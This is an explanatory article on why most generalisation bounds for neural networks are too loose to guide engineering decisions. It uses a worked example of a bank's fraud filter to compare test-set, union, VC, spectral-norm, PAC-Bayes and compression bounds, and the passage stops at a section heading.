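# Generalisation bounds for neural networks: why most cannot guide engineering decisions, and when a bound on deployed error can be used

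## What does a generalisation bound promise, and when would it change a decision?

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will be wrong on new data. It consists of the model's error rate on a sample of examples with known answers, plus a margin that a theorem sets wide enough to cover bad luck in the sample. These theorems come from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1960s and applies to all kinds of models.

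Neural networks are the hard case for generalisation bounds. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Most bounds that start from a network's error on its training data are far too high to use. But a bound of nearly the same form, calculated for the same network from labelled examples kept out of training, can be within a percentage point or two of the measured error. Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from a single term in the formula.

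### The quantities involved

In a hypothetical example, a bank has a network that scores each incoming email between 0 and 1, and a filter that flags the email as fraudulent if the score passes a threshold. The bank also has 10,000 emails that its staff have sorted by hand.

The filter's true error, or risk, is the probability that it gets a new email wrong. (More generally, risk is the average loss on new data, where the loss is a penalty for each answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error.) Nobody can observe the true error, but the bank can measure an empirical error, which is the share of wrong answers in a particular sample. If the filter gets 400 emails out of 10,000 wrong, its empirical error on that sample is 4%. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the error on the training data.

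The bank can use the 4% to bound the true error only if its emails are independent draws from one distribution and future emails come from that distribution too. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, states both assumptions at the start of his chapter on bounds and warns that the results are invalid without them. The independence assumption can easily fail. If half of the bank's emails are near-copies from a handful of fraud campaigns, it has closer to 5,000 independent examples than 10,000, and a formula that uses 10,000 will give too small a margin.

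Even a fairly drawn sample can be misleading. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and Seldin remarks that anyone who sees this is doomed to the wrong conclusion. Every bound therefore has a failure probability δ, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the limit false. If many banks each drew their own sample and computed their own limit with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a false limit, and those banks might see no sign of this in their data.

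The hypothesis class is the set of all models that the procedure could have returned, not just the one it did return.

### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose the bank finished its filter, including the threshold, before anyone ran it on the 10,000 emails. Each email then gives a loss of 0 or 1. These losses are independent, their average is the empirical error, and their expected value is the true error, so Hoeffding's inequality (1963) applies. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

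The proof multiplies the total shortfall over the n values by a positive number λ and exponentiates the result, so that large shortfalls weigh heavily. Because the values are independent, the expected value of this exponential is a product of n factors. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), since each value lies between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k) then shows that the average shortfall is at least t with probability at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλt). Choosing λ = 4t minimises this bound, giving exp(−2nt²).

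Now set exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ empirical error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The bank's filter has an error of 4% on the sample, so with 95% confidence its true error is at most 5.2%.

Halving the margin takes four times as many emails, but raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only widens it from 1.2 to 1.9 points. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the margin is the same for a filter with ten weights and one with ten billion. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), a paper that certifies networks through their internal representations, takes it as long established that error on a fresh sample plus a sharp inequality of this kind already gives useful guarantees. A bound of this kind, computed from labelled data that played no part in producing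 the model, is called a test-set bound.

### Paying for choice

Suppose instead that the bank fixes the network but tries 200 thresholds on the 10,000 emails and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The calculation above no longer applies to the chosen threshold, which had the fewest errors partly because it suited these particular emails. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that the calculation fails because the choice depends on the whole sample, so the chosen model's losses on different examples are no longer independent of one another.

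The usual repair is to make the limit hold for every candidate at once, so that it holds for the winner however the bank picked it. Learning theorists call this property uniform convergence. For a finite class the tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Give each of M models its own failure allowance of δ/M, and the total stays within δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives, for all M models together,

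true error ≤ empirical error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The price of choosing is the term ln M. For 200 thresholds it is 5.3, and the margin rises from 1.2 points to 2.0.

In the last version of the example, the bank uses the same 10,000 emails to train the network itself, which has a million weights. The formula still applies because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, which makes the class of possible networks finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the discretization trick. At 32 bits a weight, there are at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 different networks. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, which gives a margin of 33.3.

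| What the bank chose using the 10,000 emails | Models charged for | ln M | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the filter was already fixed | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| One of 200 thresholds | 200 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| All the weights of the network | 2^32,000,000 | about 22,000,000 | about 3,330 |

So even if the network makes no mistakes on its training emails, the bank can conclude only that the network's true error is below about 3,330%.

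The last two rows use the same sample size, δ and theorem, and differ only in how many alternatives the bound has to cover. With a million candidate thresholds, the margin would be only 2.9 points. A network with a million *weights* makes the bound useless, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) counts the alternatives in bits. Recording which of K configurations someone chose takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so the threshold takes 8 bits and the network 32 million. With 10,000 emails, the margin passes 10 points at about 280 bits.

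Most unusable bounds differ from most usable ones in how many models they have to account for. A training-based bound, computed from the data the model learned from, has to account in some way for every model that training might have returned, which loosens the bound. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are loosened less for models that were likely, or short to describe, under a rule fixed in advance. A test-set bound has to account for only one model, or a few.

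The large margin that the union bound adds for a large hypothesis class is sometimes justified. Seldin imagines a learner that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the hypothesis class contains every assignment of even and odd to them, and the learner sees a sample of n. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but at least half the students are missing from the sample and the learner can only guess their birthdays, so its expected true error is at least 25%. The union bound gives a margin of 83 points or more, which is loose, but it is correct not to certify that this learner has low error.

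For neural networks, the penalty for the size of the class looks much less reasonable. Sutherland objects that the union bound ignores all structure in the class. If one weight changes by 0.00001, the formula treats the result as a separate model with its own chance of a misleading score, although the two models make almost exactly the same mistakes. In her example of a 100-megabyte network, the argument needs about 28 billion examples to show, with only 50% probability, that training gets within 20 points of the best network in the class. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says that guarantees given before training seem to require an absurd number of examples, perhaps trillions, for tasks on which networks do well with thousands. The 3,330 points result from how the bound counts models and are not evidence that the bank's network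 is bad.

### Computable, non-vacuous, actionable

An engineer needs more from a bound than that it can be calculated or that it is below 100%, though papers on the subject often present either as a success.

A bound is computable if the person who needs it can calculate its value. Many bounds don't meet even this requirement. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022), a thesis, observes that in practice people take bounds as a sign that a method is well founded and do not report them as grounds for confidence in a particular model, perhaps because the formulas contain constants that are hard to know. One can estimate these constants, but Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) point out in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that such numerical approximations bring a bound down to a plausible size by giving up its soundness, so the result may be a good guess but is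 no longer a proved limit.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what one knew without it. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. The line does not really fall at 100%, though. With ten equally common classes a random guesser is wrong 90% of the time, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that one family of bounds, based on partitioning the space of inputs, came out close to that figure on two standard sets of images. Those bounds are computable and lie below 100%, and they would not help anyone decide anything. (Usage varies. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reserves "non-vacuous" for predictions close to the true error, which is a much stricter test.)

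A bound is actionable if it can change a decision, which depends as much on the decision as on the bound. Suppose the bank won't deploy a filter with a true error above 5.5%. The filter fixed in advance passes because its limit is 5.2%. If the best of the 200 thresholds also made 400 errors, its limit would be 6.0% and it would fail. Both would pass if the bank allowed 7%, and neither would if it allowed only 3%. A limit of 30% is non-vacuous if guessing would do worse, but it is too high for a filter to pass under any of these rules.

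### What different decisions need

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker write that a tight bound could help researchers design better learning methods and assure practitioners that the performance they observed will last after deployment. They judge that the classical bounds, which hold uniformly over a whole class of models, typically offer "little actionable signal for design or deployment" for modern networks. Each of these two purposes involves particular decisions, which require different things from a bound.

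A bound can support a decision to release only if it is tight enough to meet the requirement and applies to the system that will actually run. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), most earlier non-vacuous bounds required heavily compressing the network and then retraining it, so they gave no direct guarantee for the original. If the bank certifies a compressed copy of its filter but deploys the original, the guarantee does not directly cover the filter in use.

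A loose bound can still help in choosing between models if it ranks them reliably. Limits of 300% for one network and 400% for another would be useful if the network with the lower limit were reliably the better one. However, Lyle reports that the bounds are too loose to be informative and that, in large experiments, many of the complexity measures they use correlated negatively with good generalisation.

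Setting a threshold requires a limit that holds for all candidate settings at once. The union bound gives such a limit, and in the bank's case this adds less than one point.

Solving the formula for n gives the amount of data to collect, n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2t². For a margin of one point at δ = 0.05, a single fixed model needs about 15,000 examples, a figure that *Generalization in Classification* also gives. The choice among 200 thresholds needs about 41,500, and the million-weight network about 111 billion. To bring its tuned threshold under the 5.5% rule, the bank needs a margin of 1.5 points, and so about 18,400 emails instead of 10,000, provided the error on the larger sample stays at 4%. A bound can guide data collection only if it falls as the data grow. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) cites work that found leading bounds rising with the size of the training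 set while the actual error fell, so planning by them would wrongly favour using less data.

The same paper criticises test-set bounds for not explaining why a network generalises. The criticism seems right as a point about scientific theory, but it matters less to the bank, which has to decide whether to switch the filter on.

### Two things outside every bound of this kind

First, the bound does not apply to individual cases. True error is an average over a distribution, so a limit of 5.2% does not mean that any given email has at most a 5.2% chance of a wrong label. The filter could be wrong on every email in a language that makes up 3% of the traffic and still meet its limit, provided it was right on nearly all the rest.

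The other is a change in the distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but the accuracy can change dramatically. Lyle mentions a hospital that replaces an imaging device. Lamb and colleagues study one language model judging whether another's outputs are safe. Their certificate holds only while the other model's weights, system prompt, method of generating text and mix of incoming prompts stay the same. If any of them changes, the developer has to compute the certificate again. The bank is worse placed than most, because fraudsters will change their wording once the filter starts to catch them. Its 5.2% limit applies to emails like the ones its staff sorted. Sorting more emails from the same period would shrink the margin around that figure, but the limit still would not cover next year's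 emails.

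## Why do bounds based on a network's size or weights come out so loose?

The union bound counts networks separately even when they give the same answer on every email in the bank's sample. Since the 1970s, learning theorists have avoided this by counting the different patterns of answers that a class of models can give on the sample, instead of the models themselves. This works well for simple classes, but it helps little with neural networks, because a network of ordinary size can produce almost any pattern of answers.

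### Counting patterns of answers

Suppose the bank considers every possible threshold on its filter's score, instead of 200. There are infinitely many, so ln M is infinite, and so is the margin from the union bound. But once the bank has sorted its 10,000 emails by score, a threshold can only cut the list at one of 10,001 places. With 10,001 in place of M, the margin is about 2.5 points, leaving aside some constants that the full proof adds.

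The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how quickly the number of patterns can grow. A class shatters a set of examples if, for every way of giving each example one of two labels, some model in the class matches all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold flags the lower-scoring of two emails and passes the higher. Straight lines dividing a plane have VC dimension 3.

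If the VC dimension is d and the sample size n is larger than d, there are at most (en/d)^d patterns, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of that number grows slowly with n, so the margin shrinks towards zero as n increases. But if the class can shatter the whole sample, all 2^n patterns are possible and ln M is about 0.69n. The n then cancels out of the formula, and the margin stays at 59 points or more however many examples the bank collects.

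Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility on a scale from 0 to 1. Toss a coin for each training example and write down +1 or −1. Find the model in the class whose answers, also written as +1 and −1, agree best with the tosses, and average the product of toss and answer over the examples. This score is 1 if the model matches every toss and 0 if it matches half of them. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over all possible tosses, and in the standard theorem for two labels

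true error ≤ empirical error + Rademacher complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Complexity is 0 for a single fixed model and 1 for a class of models that can match any sequence of coin tosses. A complexity of 1 puts the upper bound on error at 100% or above.

Neither measure can fall when a network gets wider, since the wider network can copy the narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero. Reaching the worst case also takes few weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct examples, where d is now the number of values in each input. The network first uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, which puts the examples in order along a line. It then uses n units, each with a cut-off just below a different example. A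 unit outputs zero up to its cut-off and rises steadily after it. Only the first unit is active at the first example, so its output weight can be set to give the right label there. The second unit's output weight can then be set to give the right label for the second example without changing the output for the first, and so on up the line.

For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, 2n + d is 102,352 weights, which is small by the standards of the field. But the number of weights is only a rough guide to flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

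*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a VC bound whose margin is proportional to Lh/√n for a network with L layers of h units each, trained on n examples. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network with five layers of 1,024 units and 32,768 training examples has a margin of about 2,800 percentage points, which would drop below 100 only with more than 26 million examples.

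### Training on random labels

These calculations leave open the possibility, which many people hoped was true, that a network *could* fit anything but ordinary training only ever reaches the well-behaved part of the class. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several networks with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of examples. They kept the settings they had used for the true labels.

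With the true labels and no special measures against overfitting, all four networks below reached a training error of zero.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
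| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Random labels bear no relation to the images, so the test error was no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the networks still memorised the training labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. They also fitted images of pure noise. As Zhang and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

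Any bound whose margin depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples gives the same margin for training on true labels as for training on random ones. The bound must hold for every distribution, including the one with random labels, where the small Inception's test error was 90 points above its training error. The margin must therefore be at least about 90 points for the network trained on true labels too, although its measured gap was 14, and a cleverer proof or better constants cannot reduce it further.

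Restricting the class to networks that gradient descent can reach doesn't help either, since gradient descent reached the networks that had memorised noise. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish networks trained on true labels from those that memorised random ones.

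The usual measures against overfitting could not explain the good results either. Without random cropping or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the small Inception's test error on true labels rose only from about 11% to 14%. However, Alexnet failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay, so the argument does not rule out a useful bound for Alexnet trained that way.

The retrospective essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* says the experiment ended the optimism of the time, but concedes that "killed" is an exaggeration and that the experiment left many theoretical approaches untouched.

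Sterkenburg and colleagues add a more general argument. If a share q of labels is unpredictable noise, no model can have a true error below q, so a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it trained on. If q is 3%, no valid limit on the gap can be below 3%, but a limit of 4% would still be useful to the bank. Their conclusion that bounds on the gap would be vacuous therefore does not seem to follow. The argument does refute the older idea that a good learner's training error must be close to its true error.

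### Measuring the trained weights

The random-label result applies to bounds that ignore which network training produced. A natural response is to make the margin depend on some measured property of the trained network, so that a network fitted to noise gets a higher limit. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) proved the best-known bounds of this kind.

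Bounds based on a network's weights start from the classification margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin that a bound adds to the empirical error is a different quantity, which the rest of this section calls the penalty. An example with a large classification margin keeps its label even if the weights change slightly. The size of the change it can tolerate depends on how strongly the layers amplify changes. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which multiplying by its weights can lengthen a vector. The product of the spectral norms of all the layers limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.

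Without constants and logarithms, and in the form that Nagarajan and Kolter give, the bound is

true error ≤ share of training examples with classification margin at most γ + B · L√h · (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) · R / (γ√n).

Here B is the length of the longest input, s₁ to s_L are the layers' spectral norms, and γ is a classification margin the user chooses. R is the distance training moved the weights from their random starting values, with each layer's distance divided by that layer's spectral norm. Bartlett and his co-authors measure this distance differently, which cancels the factor L√h, so width and depth no longer appear explicitly.

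This approach no longer counts networks with nearly the same weights separately, which answers that complaint about the union bound. But the proofs still rely on uniform convergence. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the measured norm defines a class, such as all networks with norms up to that size, and the theorem covers every network in it.

The product of spectral norms also makes the penalty very large. If each layer can double the length of a vector, the product is 32 for five layers and about a million for twenty. Real inputs seldom get the maximum stretch at every layer, but the bound is calculated as if they did.

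Nagarajan and Kolter then found a worse problem. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using between 128 and 32,768 examples. They updated the weights after every single example and stopped once 99% of the training set had a classification margin of at least 10. As n grew,

- the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43;
- the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4;
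- the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n;
- the penalties in both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

The last figure roughly follows from the two before it. If the growth in the product is spread evenly over five layers, each spectral norm grows as n^0.2, and the distance divided by the spectral norm also grows as n^0.2. Multiplying this by n for the product and dividing by √n gives n^0.7. The bound therefore grows with more data, because the weight terms in its numerator grow faster than the √n in its denominator.

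At these rates, going from 128 examples to 32,768 cut the test error by a factor of about 11 while the penalties rose by a factor of about 43. The penalties ranged from roughly ten thousand to several hundred thousand, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is wrong. The crude VC bound is also very large, but it falls as the amount of data grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the rate at which they grow with n depends on the training settings and the measured exponents are not universal. Choosing a larger γ did not remove the growth. They also tried replacing the distance from the starting weights with the distance between two networks trained from the same start on different samples, but that grew with n too. They suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself rather than any particular norm.

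### A data set that defeats uniform convergence

To test the suspicion, Nagarajan and Kolter applied uniform convergence to the smallest class of models that could still yield a guarantee. This class contains only the models that the training procedure returns on typical samples, all of which have a tiny true error. Even for this class, they constructed cases in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound.

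Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and an input in two parts. The first part is a signal, equal to 2u for one label and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is D numbers of Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. D is much larger than n.

The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal parts point in the same direction and sum to 2nu. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, and their sum is a long random vector that contains a trace of every training example. The classifier outputs the sign of the dot product between a new input and these weights.

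Take D = 1,000n for illustration. For an input with label +1, the score comes out as follows.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | +4 | 0, give or take 1 | about +4 | right |
| Training example | +4 | about +32 | about +36 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | +4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

A new example's noise has almost nothing in common with the noise stored in the weights, so the signal determines the answer and the classifier errs on fewer than one new example in 10,000. A training example's noise matches the noise stored from that example, which adds 32 to the score. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the 32 to −32. This outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

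A theorem can't exclude such a reversed data set as part of the failure probability δ, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence allows the theorem to exclude only one collection of samples, with total probability at most δ, for all models together. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its reversal is in that collection. The classifier trained on one of these samples belongs to the class and has a true error close to zero, but its empirical error on the reversed sample is 100%. The bound must cover this difference, so it must be close to 100 percentage points.

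A test-set bound avoids this because its δ only has to cover the samples that are misleading about one classifier. Once that classifier is fixed, a fresh sample is very unlikely to be the classifier's training set with the noise reversed.

The linear case is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The network had two layers and 100,000 hidden units, and it had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples, n, rose from about 4,000 to about 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified every point in it.

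Pictures of the decision boundary showed why. Near a training point, it bulged far enough to take in the matching point on the other sphere. Near a random new point, it mostly ran between the spheres, where it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with many tiny distortions around the training points that hardly affect the test error. The sphere experiment supports the conjecture for one data set and one kind of network. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence could still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, because their results don't rule it out.

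### Would a one-sided bound escape?

The reversed data set is an odd objection because it makes the classifier look far worse than it is. The classifier's empirical error there is 100%, while its true error is almost zero. The bank is worried about samples that make the classifier look better than it is. It needs an upper limit on the true error, and an inequality that ruled out only those samples would be enough.

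Nagarajan and Kolter accept the point. They say that their theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions, and would not apply to a purely one-sided bound. In their linear case, a good one-sided bound clearly exists. Every classifier in the reduced class has a true error of at most ε, so its true error cannot exceed its empirical error by more than ε. But using this bound requires already knowing that the true error is small, which the bound was supposed to establish.

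A one-sided bound could in principle be tighter than a two-sided one, but the standard tools do not provide a way to prove it from the training data without also proving the other side. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated as upper limits only, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that in their examples these bounds also cannot be smaller than the two-sided bound.

### Tight for every learner and every distribution

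In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider any formula that takes a training set and a trained model and returns a limit on the true error, not just formulas based on uniform convergence. They call a bound tight if the limit is close to the true error with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every combination of learning algorithm and distribution.

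They call a setting "overparameterised" if there are so many possible distributions, and so few examples, that no algorithm can be expected to learn whichever distribution it meets. More exactly, when someone draws a distribution at random from a given collection and draws n examples from it, no algorithm gets its error below α with probability 1 − β. This definition does not depend on the number of weights.

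In such a setting no bound of this kind is uniformly tight. Suppose Seldin's learner, which guesses birthdays from ID numbers after seeing n of 2n students, returns an assignment that fits all n. If it was built to favour that assignment, and the assignment happens to be correct, its true error is zero. If it filled in the other n birthdays arbitrarily, its true error is about 25%. The training set and the returned model are the same in both cases, so the formula must return the same number, which is at least 12.5 points out in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no such bound is uniformly tight for any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. They also show that if a formula works for the learners built to favour the correct answer, it fails on roughly half of all the other combinations of learner and distribution.

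Gastpar and colleagues study bounds that can also use a full description of the training procedure, which might make them tighter. They prove that, in the overparameterised setting, an algorithm that learns one group of distributions well must do badly on others. If samples from the two groups look alike, no formula can determine from the training set whether the algorithm has succeeded.

They show this for linear functions in modular arithmetic, where any two different functions disagree on a fixed share of inputs. With 11 labels, a learner that has too few examples to identify the function has a true error of either 0 or about 91%. If the learner has a built-in linear preference among the functions that fit, any estimate of its true error will be off by at least 45 percentage points in more than 40% of cases, whereas choosing between 0 and 91% by coin toss would be wrong half the time.

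These theorems do not rule out bounds that list the distributions for which they are meant to be tight, or bounds that assume the training algorithm cannot learn the troublesome classes. Gastpar and colleagues urge anyone who proposes a bound for large networks to state one or the other explicitly. The theorems also do not apply to bounds that use data kept out of training, because they cover only formulas that use the training set.

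The authors acknowledge that it is debatable how many published bounds their theorems cover. They take what they call an expansive view, which includes VC, Rademacher and spectral-norm bounds, some PAC-Bayes measures and some compression bounds. They grant that others may object that their definition of overparameterisation doesn't fit the cases of interest, that particular bounds don't meet their definitions, or that uniform tightness isn't an important property.

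The last objection is strong for a decision like the bank's, because the bank only needs a bound that is tight for its own network and its own emails. A valid bound holds whether or not it is tight elsewhere, and anyone who computes it can see whether it came out at 5% or 500%. The theorems do show that no single formula can give tight bounds for every large network on every problem.

In a sequel, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study when a particular algorithm has tight bounds over a given collection of distributions, requiring an estimate to be close only on average over the collection. They find that algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable do not have tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is stable enough do. They also relate the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. This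 fits the birthday example, in which the learner's true error could still be either 0 or 25% after the training set was known.

### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for neural networks but denies that the failure calls for a new theory. Like a neural network, a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term can fit pure noise perfectly and still find the simple pattern in orderly data. Wilson argues that generalisation depends on which models in a class the learner prefers, so measuring the size of the class was a mistake.

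An old variant of the union bound expresses this. Instead of giving all M models an equal share of the failure probability δ, fix in advance a share P(f) for each model f, with the shares adding up to at most 1. Then, for all models together,

true error ≤ empirical error + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that giving every model an equal share produces the ordinary formula with ln M. If models with short descriptions get larger shares, a network that compresses to a small file gets a small penalty, however many weights it has. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, so some recent bounds of this type get tighter as networks grow.

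Such a bound also passes the test that the class-based bounds failed. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must encode them all, which takes about 166,000 bits for almost any random labelling. The penalty is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on true labels may need far fewer bits. PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea, and researchers have used both kinds of bound to get non-vacuous limits for real networks.

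Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanation that Wilson draws from this. The length of a network's description depends on the language used to write it, so the same network could have a short description in one language and a long one in another. The bound is low only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, and the theorem doesn't show that they do. That is an assumption about the data, and they think calling such networks "simple" hides it. This is a good objection to an explanation of why networks generalise. It matters less for certifying a particular network, because the bound is valid for any language fixed before anyone sees the data, and the length of the description can be measured.

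Telgarsky, who helped derive the spectral-norm bound, offers another defence of the classical approach in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. He treats a network's error as the combined result of what it can represent, how well training optimises it and how well it generalises. He observes that the negative results assume the worst about one of these and work out the consequences for the other two, but that the three may combine favourably on reasonable data. He allows that this may sometimes be too optimistic.

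Neither reply removes the obstacle that Nagarajan and Kolter found, because their argument also covers bounds that give each model its own limit. In their linear example, these methods can't certify the trained classifier because of the noise stored in its weights. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights, a small test error and a non-vacuous bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the trained classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that earlier researchers who obtained strong bounds for compressed or otherwise modified networks may have unknowingly removed the same kind of noise.

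## How were bounds brought below chance level, and which model do they certify?

The weighted union bound gives a low limit on error only if the network was assigned a large share of the failure probability before training, and no network with millions of precisely set weights is. To get lower limits, researchers altered the network. Some added random noise to its weights, so that the guarantee covers a range of similar networks. Others compressed it into a small file. Since 2017 these methods have brought limits below chance level for image classifiers and then for language models, though the limit often applies to the altered network rather than the one people use.

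### Priors and posteriors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights for each prediction from a probability distribution Q, called the posterior. Training can produce any Q. The prior, P, is another distribution over weights, which must be fixed before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q, measures how far Q is from P. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under P.

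The sharpest common version of the bound compares two error rates, q and p, with the same measure applied to a biased coin:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, for every posterior Q at once,

kl(empirical error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The limit is the largest true error that satisfies this inequality, and a computer can find it by trying values. Because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the true error is also at most the empirical error plus the square root of half the right-hand side. This second limit resembles the earlier formulas but is looser, especially when the empirical error is small.

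The proof shows why the prior P must be chosen without using the sample. For one fixed network, the average of exp(n · kl(empirical‖true)) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. If P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over samples. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to n · kl(empirical‖true) bounds the average kl under Q. Since kl is convex, the same bound holds for the kl between the average empirical and true error rates.

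If someone chose the prior P after seeing the sample, the averaging over samples would no longer be valid. They could set P equal to Q, making the divergence zero, and a network that had memorised random labels would get an error bound close to 0%. P may still depend on other data, including a part of the training set that the rest of the calculation leaves out.

### What a file costs

If Q puts all its probability on a single network f, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)), and PAC-Bayes reduces to the weighted union bound. A compression bound takes P from a file format. A network whose file is C bits long gets a share of about 2 to the power −C, with a small deduction for marking where the file ends. The bound is then

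true error ≤ empirical error + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The file has to contain everything needed to rebuild the network, except what the format fixed in advance. Solving for C gives the file size allowed for a given penalty. A penalty of 10 points allows about one bit for every 35 training examples, and a penalty of 100 points allows about three bits per example. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, 100 points allows a file of about 460 kilobytes. ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 25.6 million weights, takes about 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight.

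### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2022

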